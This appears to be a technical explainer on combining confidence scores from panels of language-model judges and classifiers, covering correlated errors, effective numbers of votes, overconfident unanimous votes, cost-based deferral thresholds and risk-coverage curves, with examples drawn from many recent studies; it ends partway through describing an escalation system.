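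Another method averages probabilities for whole answers. On multiple-choice questions, these probabilities can come from those of the option letters. For other questions, a developer can sample each model several times and use the share of samples that give each answer. The averaged distribution is a linear pool, and its confidence is its highest probability.

Counting votes requires only each member's final answer. The confidence is the vote share, the fraction of members that chose the winning answer. This is the probability a linear pool would give the winning answer if every member assigned probability 1 to its own answer.

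The last method combines the answers by Bayes' rule. For independent evidence, this means adding the members' log-odds relative to the base rate. The confidence is the resulting probability.

Suppose five models give yes probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the base rate is 0.5.

| Method | Confidence in yes |
|---|---|
| Averaging answer probabilities | 0.68 |
| Counting votes | 0.80 |
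| Bayes' rule, assuming independence | 0.988 |

Voting rounds each model's probability to 0 or 1, which here makes the panel look more certain than averaging does. Bayes' rule gives the highest figure because it treats the five models' probabilities as independent evidence.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Let $e_m$ be 1 if member $m$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each member's error has variance $v$ and that the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The share of members that are wrong then has variance

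$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m\right) = \frac{Mv + M(M-1)\rho v}{M^2} = v\,\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}.$$

For $n$ independent members, the variance would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent members:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}.$$

The same expression is the extremizing factor for forecasters with correlated noise. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.4 no panel is equivalent to more than 2.5 independent votes. If nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes, then $9/(1+8\rho) = 2$ and the correlation is about 0.44.

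Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found correlations of about that size. The judges were nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two explanations fits a story, and in RewardBench, which of two responses is better. Each test had 1,000 questions. For the first three, the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

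| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Rewording the prompt or changing the sampling temperature hardly affected the result on MNLI, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 votes. Choosing judges from different developers also made little difference. Two models from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, versus 0.39 for models from different developers. For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the first three tasks.

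A larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three inference tasks and got only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, which implies correlations of 0.43 to 0.49.

The number also depends on what counts as an error. If 60% of annotators chose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, the two minority labels are equally wrong under a simple right-or-wrong score. Li and colleagues also compared the panel's vote shares with the annotators' and calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would match the annotators' shares equally closely. By this measure, the 32 judges were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 humans on the three tasks. Larger panels of the same kind were projected to reach at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

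Repeated answers from one model are often worth even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), 15 open models made rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were worth 1.10 independent ones. Averaging thirty reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.591, which would make thirty answers worth 1.65. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found somewhat more independence in predictions of product experiment results, where 16 votes were worth 1.9 to 2.6.

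### Why a unanimous vote can be overconfident

Averaging lowers confidence only where members disagree. When every member votes for the same answer, the vote share is 100%, however often such answers are wrong. The individual votes are already overconfident, because each counts as 100% confidence even though members make mistakes. On MNLI, the judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so their votes were overconfident by 32.5 percentage points before pooling.

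Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would be right about 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Two independent judges would be right about 90% of the time when they agree, which is much closer to the measured figure. This assumes each judge is right 67.5% of the time and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong labels, so that both are right on 45.6% of questions and both choose the same wrong label on 5.3%.

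The close match is partly luck, because the effective number does not determine how reliable a unanimous vote is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that with three or more members, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the members are wrong together. For example, suppose two panels each have three models that answer yes-or-no questions, and each model is wrong half the time. The number of wrong members is always one or three in the first panel, and always zero or two in the second. If the possible patterns of errors in each panel are equally likely, no two members' errors are correlated, so both panels have an effective number of three, but every unanimous vote is wrong in the first panel and right in the second.

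It also matters whether wrong members choose the same wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for how often a panel is unanimously wrong:

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

Here $a$ is the members' average accuracy, and $s$ is the chance that a wrong member picks the most tempting wrong answer. The product is the chance that all $M$ members are wrong, assuming that difficulty follows a beta distribution across questions.

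If four members each have an accuracy of 0.7 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, all four are wrong on 12.3% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. All four are right on 49.5%. When $s$ is 0.3, they share a wrong answer on only 0.1% of questions, and 99.8% of unanimous votes are right. When $s$ is 0.9, they share a wrong answer on 8.1% of questions, and 86.0% of unanimous votes are right. The panel is equivalent to 1.6 independent votes in both cases.

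Unanimity is so reliable in mathematics partly because a wrong calculation can produce almost any number, while a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers. Liu's panel had four models from different developers. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of a set of medical questions.

| Study | Questions | Share with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were right |
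|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | MATH-500 (mathematics) | 85% | 99.5% |
| Liu | GPQA (graduate science) | about 13% | 76.9% |
| Liu | MMLU-Pro (exams) | about 48% | 70.2% |
| *Unanimously Wrong* | MedQA (medical exams) | 59% | 86.6% |
| *Unanimously Wrong* | MedXpertQA (harder medical questions) | 29% | 21.0% |

Liu's figure for MMLU-Pro is probably too low. The panel's majority answer was right on only 45.8% of the questions, although the panel included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 85.0% by itself in Chen's test on the same benchmark. A fault in the prompts or the grading could explain this gap and would also make some correct unanimous answers look wrong.

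New evidence can expose some of these shared errors. *Unanimously Wrong* gave the models retrieved documents with arguments against their unanimous answer, and 14.0 to 26.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3 to 5.5% of right ones.

Agreement among one model's repeated answers can mislead in the same way. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered GPQA questions several times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, its majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

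Vote share can also be too low, as the average was for forecasters with independent signals. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), vote share was mostly too low on trivia and school mathematics and mostly too high on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

Letting panel members discuss their answers makes vote share less informative. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), the panel's majority was wrong 24 times before discussion, and 16 of those votes were split, a sign that the answer might be wrong. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong 22 times, and all 22 votes were unanimous. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Disagreement is therefore more useful as a confidence score when it is measured before the debate.

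### How often models choose the same wrong answer

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, includes only the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
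| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models gave the same wrong answer more often when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also did so more often, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these similarities. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A difference in developer is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent.

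Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes the models' probabilities into account:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models' answers match if each model draws one at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two independent models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers. If two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.7 on questions with ten options, their expected agreement is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2/9 = 0.50$. If their observed agreement is 0.60, the measure is $(0.60 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.20$.

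Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. But models rarely spread their errors evenly across the wrong options, so one tempting wrong option can raise the similarity measure even if the models learned nothing from each other or from the same text.

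Reducing the correlation may do less good than making the members more accurate. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), two models judge the same false claim. If they wrongly accept such claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, they both accept one at a rate of

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

When two models both have an error rate of 0.2, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces shared errors to 4.2%. In experiments with classifiers that read the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

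Shared errors also limit how much voting can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

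The 87% is hard to compare with the leaderboard figures. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then a question that only one model failed counts as 100%, and random errors would produce a figure well above one third.

### When every model is wrong

Chen measured how often every model in a panel gets a question wrong. A router or a vote that must pick one member's answer can't be right on those questions. The largest panel had 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%.

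Some of these joint failures may not be mathematical mistakes. On 94.8% of the problems, at least one of the 67 models was right, but Liu's panel of four reached 95.6% by majority vote on the full set of 500. Since a majority vote of four models should not beat always choosing the best answer from 67, part of the difference probably comes from grading, limits on answer length or the selection of problems.

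The format of the questions had a large effect on how often every model failed. On multiple-choice GPQA questions, the models never all failed on the same question. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for written answers, all the models failed on 10 of them (12.7%).

Removing the options therefore makes it more likely that all the members are wrong, but it may also make them less likely to agree on one wrong answer. Chen's figures show the highest accuracy that choosing among the members could achieve, but not how often the panel is confidently wrong, because when members give 67 different wrong answers, each answer gets a very small share of the vote.

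### What evidence-combining rules did to calibration

Few studies of panels report how well calibrated the pooled probability is. One that does is *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026), which combined nine models of up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. Their jury model estimates each member's reliability without an answer key. It guesses the right answers from the members' responses, rates each member by how much it supported those guesses, uses the ratings to improve the guesses, and repeats. It then applies Bayes' rule. An answer from a member with reliability $\pi$ adds

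$$\ln\frac{\pi m}{1-\pi}$$

to that answer's score, where $m$ is the number of other answers that the panel proposed.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.0% |
| Plain average of answer probabilities | 71.4% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Jury model | 76.9% |

The jury model was the most accurate, but its average confidence of 0.991 exceeded its accuracy by 0.222. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.223, so almost all of that error was overconfidence.

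The model assumes that members make independent errors given the right answer. Rozza and colleagues found that members agreed on wrong answers more often than this assumption implies. By default, the model also counts eight samples from each member as eight separate pieces of evidence. With two candidate answers and a reliability of 0.7, one sample gives a confidence of 0.7, but eight matching samples from the same member give odds of about 879 to 1, or a confidence of 0.999. On the multiple-choice questions, the samples were drawn from probabilities the member had already computed, so repeating them added no information.

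Rozza and colleagues tried a version that accounts for shared errors, but it was slightly less accurate. They advise recalibrating the jury's probabilities before using them as a measure of confidence. Pooling first and then calibrating also worked best for ensembles of classifiers.

A second study, *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), compares a plain mean with evidence-combining rules on the same scores. A language model read cases from the European Court of Human Rights and estimated the probability that the court had found a violation. It gave one estimate for the whole case and one for each paragraph of facts. The paragraphs take the place of panel members, so the study tests the pooling rules but not the independence of different models. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on 200 cases, half of them violations.

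| Source of the probability | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate for the whole case | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Plain mean of the paragraph scores | 0.160 | 0.125 |
| Evidence-combining rules | 0.457 | 0.463 |

The evidence-combining rules included Bayes' rule and Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative that sets aside part of the probability for ignorance. They nearly tripled the ECE for Claude Opus 4.8 but ranked its cases almost as well as the single estimate did, with an AUROC of 0.816 compared with 0.830.

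Saka blames a mismatched prior for pulling the probabilities towards a violation. The Bayesian rule used a base rate of 89.8%, the share of violations in the training cases, but violations made up only half of the test sample.

The paper's formula supports part of this explanation. With base rate $b$ and paragraph scores $p_i$, the odds of a violation are

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\prod_i \frac{p_i/(1-p_i)}{b/(1-b)}.$$

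The prior odds are 8.8. The formula multiplies by them once but divides by them once per paragraph, so moderate scores lower the estimated probability of a violation. If five paragraphs each score 0.7, the formula gives a probability of 1.1%. The wrong base rate causes a large error in this example, but in the opposite direction from the one Saka describes.

A correct base rate would only partly solve the problem. With $b = 0.5$, the same five scores give 98.6%, which is justified only if the paragraphs are independent evidence. Facts from one case usually overlap, and an average case has 20 to 25 paragraphs. The plain mean stays at 0.7 in both calculations because it uses no base rate and does not count each paragraph as new evidence. Saka reports that recalibrating with a single parameter removed nearly all of the fused score's calibration error.

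### Shared training, hard questions and wrong answer keys

Language models may make correlated errors because they learned the same false claims from the same texts. Their errors would also be correlated if some questions were hard for every model, or if the answer key were wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that the correlations they report cannot be used to distinguish these causes.

Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which human annotators disagreed to a similar degree. This kept the effect of difficulty for humans but broke any other link between the judges, and the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Difficulty for humans therefore explains little of the correlation. The correlation could still come from questions that are hard for language models for other reasons, because the shuffling would remove that effect too.

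Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged possible errors for 5.5% of the questions. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so a faulty key was not the main cause of the shared errors in their study.

Among the ten hardest questions on Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found two that depended on a document the models had not received and one about a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Nearly all the models failed these four questions, but only the failures on the recent ruling clearly showed a gap in their knowledge.

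Testing the effect of shared training directly would require models that learned from different texts but are equally capable. Goel and colleagues say that making a model less similar to others without making it less capable is an open problem.

Calibrating a panel may not require knowing why its errors are correlated, as long as the calibration questions resemble those the panel will face later. Wrong answer keys are an exception because they make correct unanimous answers count as errors, so a correction fitted to them would lower the panel's confidence too much.

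## How averaging moves a deferral threshold

In deferral, an error in the confidence score does harm only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. How often that happens depends on where the threshold is, which depends on what wrong predictions and reviews cost.

### The cost rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs $E$, a review costs $R$, and the reviewer is always right. If an answer is right with probability $p$, keeping it costs $(1-p)E$ on average and deferring it costs $R$. Deferring is cheaper when

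$$p < 1 - \frac{R}{E}.$$

If an error is ten times as bad as a review, the deferral threshold is 0.9. This follows from Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. On a yes-or-no question, confidence is never below 0.5, so a review is never worthwhile if it is more than half as bad as an error.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold. Because the ECE averages over all confidence levels, it can be a poor guide to how well a system defers.

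Some errors do more harm than others. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a review and a false alarm is 10 times as bad, the system should keep the answer "benign" only when its confidence is above 0.99, but can keep "malignant" above 0.90.

Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer is right about a case with probability $r$, deferring costs $R + (1-r)E$, and the rule becomes

$$p < r - \frac{R}{E}.$$

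With a reviewer who is right 97% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.87. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) treats Chow's rule as the special case in which the second decision-maker is perfect. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) lets $r$ change over time. If a reviewer tires and their accuracy drops from 97% to 90% by the end of a shift, the threshold should drop from 0.87 to 0.80, even though the model has not changed.

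The relevant value of $r$ is the one for the case at hand. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) has a small model answer only when its calibrated confidence reaches the large model's overall accuracy on a calibration set. But models tend to fail on the same questions, so the large model is probably less accurate than usual on the cases it receives. If so, a threshold based on its overall accuracy makes the small model defer too often.

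### Two forecasters and a threshold of 0.9

The two forecasters from the earlier example are each right 80% of the time and always give their answer a probability of 0.8. Here, an error adds a loss of 10, a review adds a loss of 1, and the reviewer is always right.

When their signals are independent, the forecasters agree on 68% of questions and are right on 94.1% of those. Their average is 0.8 when they agree and 0.5 when they conflict, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 defers every question, at a cost of 1 each. A system that used the correct probability would defer only the 32% on which they conflict. Errors would then cost $0.68 \times 0.059 \times 10 = 0.40$ per question and reviews 0.32, for a total of 0.72.

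Summing the log-odds gives the correct probability here. But if the forecasters share one signal, the sum gives 0.941 on every question, so the system keeps every answer, and 20% of them are wrong.

| Rule | Independent signals: deferred | Cost per question | Shared signal: deferred | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities or the logits | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
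| Sum the log-odds | 32% | 0.72 | 0% | 2.00 |

Averaging wastes 0.28 per question when the signals are independent, while summing wastes 1.00 when they are shared.

The forecasts on one question can't show which situation applies, but a record of many questions can. Let two members answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let them agree on a share $s$. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so $a_1 + a_2$ equals $1-s$ plus twice the share on which both are right. Their accuracy when they agree is therefore

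$$\frac{a_1 + a_2 + s - 1}{2s}.$$

For two members with 80% accuracy, the answers they agree on are correct with probability 0.941 at $s = 0.68$, 0.9 at $s = 0.75$ and 0.8 at $s = 1$. If they agree on more than three quarters of the questions, this probability falls below 0.9 and the system should defer even the answers they agree on. A developer can count agreements without knowing any true answers, but needs labelled cases to estimate the accuracies. The formula doesn't extend to questions with more than two options, where two members can disagree and both be wrong.

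### Calibration and ranking

Lowering the threshold would also fix the problem with the averaged forecast, because the average ranks the cases correctly even though its probabilities are wrong. With independent signals, any threshold between 0.5 and 0.8 makes the system keep the answers on which the forecasters agree and defer the rest.

A cutoff of 0.9 chosen by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the effort of a review works as intended only if the scores are calibrated. That means answers scored near 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. When the number of reviews is fixed, which cases a system defers depends on ranking, which is how reliably the score places right answers above wrong ones. A clinic that can review 50 of its 500 daily scans will send the 50 with the lowest scores, whatever those scores are.

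Correcting a single confidence score with a strictly increasing function can fix its calibration, but it leaves the answers in the same order. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that for yes-or-no questions, any threshold on the corrected score matches some threshold on the original one. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, reports that fitting one temperature divided the ECE by 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change the error rate at any level of automation.

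A correction that maps different scores to the same value can even make deferral worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses the example of histogram binning, which gives every case in a bin the same score. If the review budget runs out partway through a bin, the system has to choose among that bin's cases at random.

With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence, as Rabanser and Papernot point out. For example, a case with logits of 1, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.576, and a case with logits of 3, 2.9 and 0 has a confidence of 0.512. Dividing the logits by 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, so the second case now ranks higher. In the first case, the higher temperature raises the probability of both other answers. In the second, the only close alternative already had nearly half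 the probability, so there was little room for it to increase.

Such swaps seem to have little effect overall. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling lowered the ECE but hardly improved the ranking of cases. Deep ensembles of five networks improved the ranking most among the methods they compared. Averaging can reorder cases because it adds information from other networks, whereas a correction that always rises with the original score uses only that score.

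### Risk-coverage curves

Researchers measure ranking by moving the cutoff $\tau$ and recording two quantities:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{answers kept}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers kept}}{\text{answers kept}}.$$

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener. With a good score, risk stays low until coverage approaches 100%. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better.

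A single forecaster whose confidence is always 0.8 is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, so its risk is 20% at any coverage. Two forecasters with independent signals are also right 80% of the time at full coverage, but their risk falls to 5.9% at 68% coverage. The second forecaster improves only the ranking of answers by confidence, so comparing accuracies would miss its contribution. A perfect ranking would keep the risk at zero up to 80% coverage.

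The cost of a system follows from its position on the curve:

$$\text{cost per case} = E \times \text{coverage} \times \text{risk} + R \times (1 - \text{coverage}).$$

This again assumes a perfect reviewer. A developer with enough labelled cases can compute the total loss at every cutoff and pick the cutoff with the lowest loss, without calibrating the score. Calibrated probabilities are still useful when losses vary from case to case, since the threshold then varies too.

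### What the average discards

Two members that both predict 0.5 have the same mean as two that predict 0.99 and 0.01. The first two are both uncertain, while the second two are both nearly certain and one of them is wrong. The entropy decomposition distinguishes these pairs, but a system that stores only the mean cannot.

With a perfect reviewer and a threshold of 0.9, the loss does no harm because the system defers both cases anyway, but it can matter with an imperfect reviewer. Suppose the first case is a photograph so blurred that a person is right only 55% of the time, and the second is a clear one that a person gets right 95% of the time. With the same costs, the thresholds are 0.45 and 0.85. The system should keep its answer for the blurred photograph, since a review would rarely help, and defer the clear one.

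Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that recalibrating an average can't restore what averaging removed. The alternative is to keep all the members' scores and fit a model that predicts the answer from them, but this takes more labelled data.

Two members can't disagree much on a yes-or-no question if their average is confident. Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, derive the limit. In terms of the average's confidence $C$, it is

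$$|p_1 - p_2| \le 2(1 - C).$$

When two members' probabilities average 0.9, they can differ by at most 0.2. In a larger group, they can differ by more. If nine members give yes a probability of 0.99 and a tenth gives it 0.09, the mean is 0.90, the same as for ten members who all give it 0.90.

### Does disagreement improve deferral?

Nazarov and colleagues tested whether disagreement between two scores helps predict errors once a system uses the averaged confidence. Their data covered 811 patients with two breast ultrasound images each. One classifier scored both images, and the average of the two scores was used to classify each case as benign or malignant. A second model ranked the patients by risk of error, using either the average's distance from 0.5 alone or both that distance and the difference between the two scores.

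| Share of patients kept | Patients kept | Errors kept: confidence only | Errors kept: with disagreement | Errors expected from random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 731 | 67 | 67 | 84.7 |
| 80% | 651 | 43 | 42 | 75.4 |

Deferring low-confidence cases removed many errors, and also using disagreement removed almost no more. Across all levels of coverage, adding disagreement gave an improvement of 0.011 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.056 better to 0.033 worse. A weaker classifier with simpler inputs gained more (0.131 points), but that interval also included zero. The "members" were one model's scores on two images, so separately trained models could give a different result.

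An overall error rate can hide how many cancers are missed. In the same data, a cutoff chosen to keep about 90% of patients kept 94.1% of the benign cases and 83.4% of the malignant ones. Of the 221 malignant cases it kept, 46 were predicted to be benign. If missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, a stricter threshold for "benign" predictions would probably help more than a disagreement score.

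The results are less favourable when models predict quantities. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) used ensembles of five models that each predicted a number and a range around it. On 18 of 20 datasets, deferring the cases where the models' predictions differed most worked less well than deferring those with the widest predicted range.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found a clear benefit from comparing the answers of different language models. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summaries. The usual score samples one model ten times and measures how much its answers differ, which fails when the model keeps repeating the same mistake. Their score takes two samples from each of the five models and measures how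 far the tested model's answers differ from those of the whole group. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, fell on all ten tasks. On HotpotQA, which needs facts from several documents, it fell from 0.304 to 0.206, though accuracy at 90% coverage rose only from 64.9% to 66.9%.

This result may only seem to contradict the ultrasound result, because the two studies used different baselines. Hamidieh and colleagues compared their score with one model's consistency, while Nazarov and colleagues started from an average. The score for language models is also close to an averaged confidence. If a model always gives the same answer, and similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 for others, the score equals one minus the linear pool's probability for that answer. The language-model study is therefore good evidence for consulting other models, but it doesn't show that disagreement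 adds anything to their average.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested disagreement between models after subtracting the variation within the tested model's own answers. Used alone, this difference was worse than the model's own consistency at ranking errors on seven of the ten tasks. It worked best on tasks with one right answer. Two good summaries of an article can share few words, so disagreement about a summary is weak evidence that the summary is wrong.

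A check that takes less compute has a second model read the finished answer instead of writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) runs the second model over the answer once and measures how low a probability it assigns to each token. This targets the errors that the first model makes with high confidence.

### When the members share the mistake

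No measure of disagreement can flag a mistake that every member makes with equal confidence. A system that defers on vote share therefore can't reduce its risk below the error rate on unanimous answers, because the strictest possible rule keeps those answers and defers everything else.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, 13.4% of the unanimous answers to MedQA questions were wrong. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a review, keeping a unanimous answer carries an average penalty of 1.34, which is more than the penalty for reviewing it. A system that has only the votes should therefore send even unanimous answers for review. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, Liu found that the panel of four models was unanimously wrong on only 0.4% of all questions, so keeping unanimous answers there is clearly worthwhile. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder mathematics problems, the panel was unanimously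 wrong on 4.0% of all questions.

A system needs evidence other than the votes to separate good unanimous answers from bad ones. *Unanimously Wrong* tests the answers against opposing documents and also checks whether the explanations behind the votes support one another. With a cutoff on these checks, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong, just under the 10% limit that follows from the example's costs.

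*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much of language models' error can be detected from their disagreement. It splits the avoidable log loss of an ensemble's members into two parts. Averaging the logits removes the first part, which equals the members' disagreement. The second part remains after averaging and includes the errors all members share. In the public model families studied, a tenfold increase in model size reduced disagreement by roughly 24 to 37%. The remainder shrank faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the avoidable loss, although that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss no model could avoid.

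Ensembles that take less compute to train show less disagreement between their members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained members together up to a certain point and separately afterwards. From the trend across several such points, they predict that separating the members halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement found between fully independent runs. Disagreement was lower still between members that differed only in LoRA adapters, which are small added sets of weights. These measurements are of next-token prediction, so the percentages may not carry over to whole answers.

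### Refitting the threshold

Adding a good member can make a system worse if the cutoff doesn't change. Suppose a developer sets a cutoff of 0.55 for the two forecasters with independent signals, so the system keeps only the answers on which they agree, at the optimal cost of 0.72. The developer then adds a third forecaster of the same quality. A two-to-one split now averages 0.6, which is above the cutoff, so the system keeps every answer.

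| System | Cutoff | Deferred | Wrong among kept | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters | 0.55 | 32% | 5.9% | 0.72 |
| Three forecasters | 0.55 | 0% | 10.4% | 1.04 |
| Three forecasters, refitted | 0.70 | 48% | 1.5% | 0.56 |

The third forecaster raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, yet the cost rises by almost half until the developer moves the cutoff.

Replacing a model causes the same problem, since different models give different scores to answers of the same quality. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compared models that decide when an assistant should interrupt a conversation with a hint. The cutoff that best balanced missed hints against false alarms was 0.62 for SmolLM2-360M and 0.13 for Gemma-3-270M. Using the 0.62 cutoff with the Gemma model would suppress many of the hints it should give.

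Merging weights can shift confidence just as far. The equal mix of Gemma-3-12B and its base model had an average confidence of about 0.71, versus 0.93 for the tuned model, so a cutoff of 0.9 would probably defer far more of the mix's answers. A merged model also produces only one set of probabilities, so a deferral rule based on disagreement between members can't be used.

New inputs can move the scores even when the models stay the same. Nazarov and colleagues used images from some ultrasound scanners to set cutoffs that would keep 90% of patients, then applied the cutoffs to images from a scanner they had left out. The cutoffs kept 92.5% to 95.9% of the new patients.

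A developer who refits the threshold to defer a fixed share of cases needs only a sample of recent scores, without labels. Holding the error rate below a limit requires many labelled cases above the cutoff. If 6 of 100 kept answers are wrong, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 2% to 13%, which is too wide to show that the rate is below 10%. With 60 wrong out of 1,000, the interval is about 5% to 8%.

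## Tests of deferral and escalation with AI judges

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's output. The judge usually reads a question and two responses and picks the better response. Nobody can check a million verdicts by hand, so developers need to know which ones to check. The systems tested so far defer a judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge or a person. A verdict counts as right if it matches a label. Some labels come from an automatic check, while others record which response most human annotators preferred, so matching one of those only means that the judge agrees with people.

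### Averaging simulated annotators

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a system that several later studies use as a starting point. Its confidence score is an average over several prompts to one judge:

1. Collect example preferences from five human annotators, five from each.
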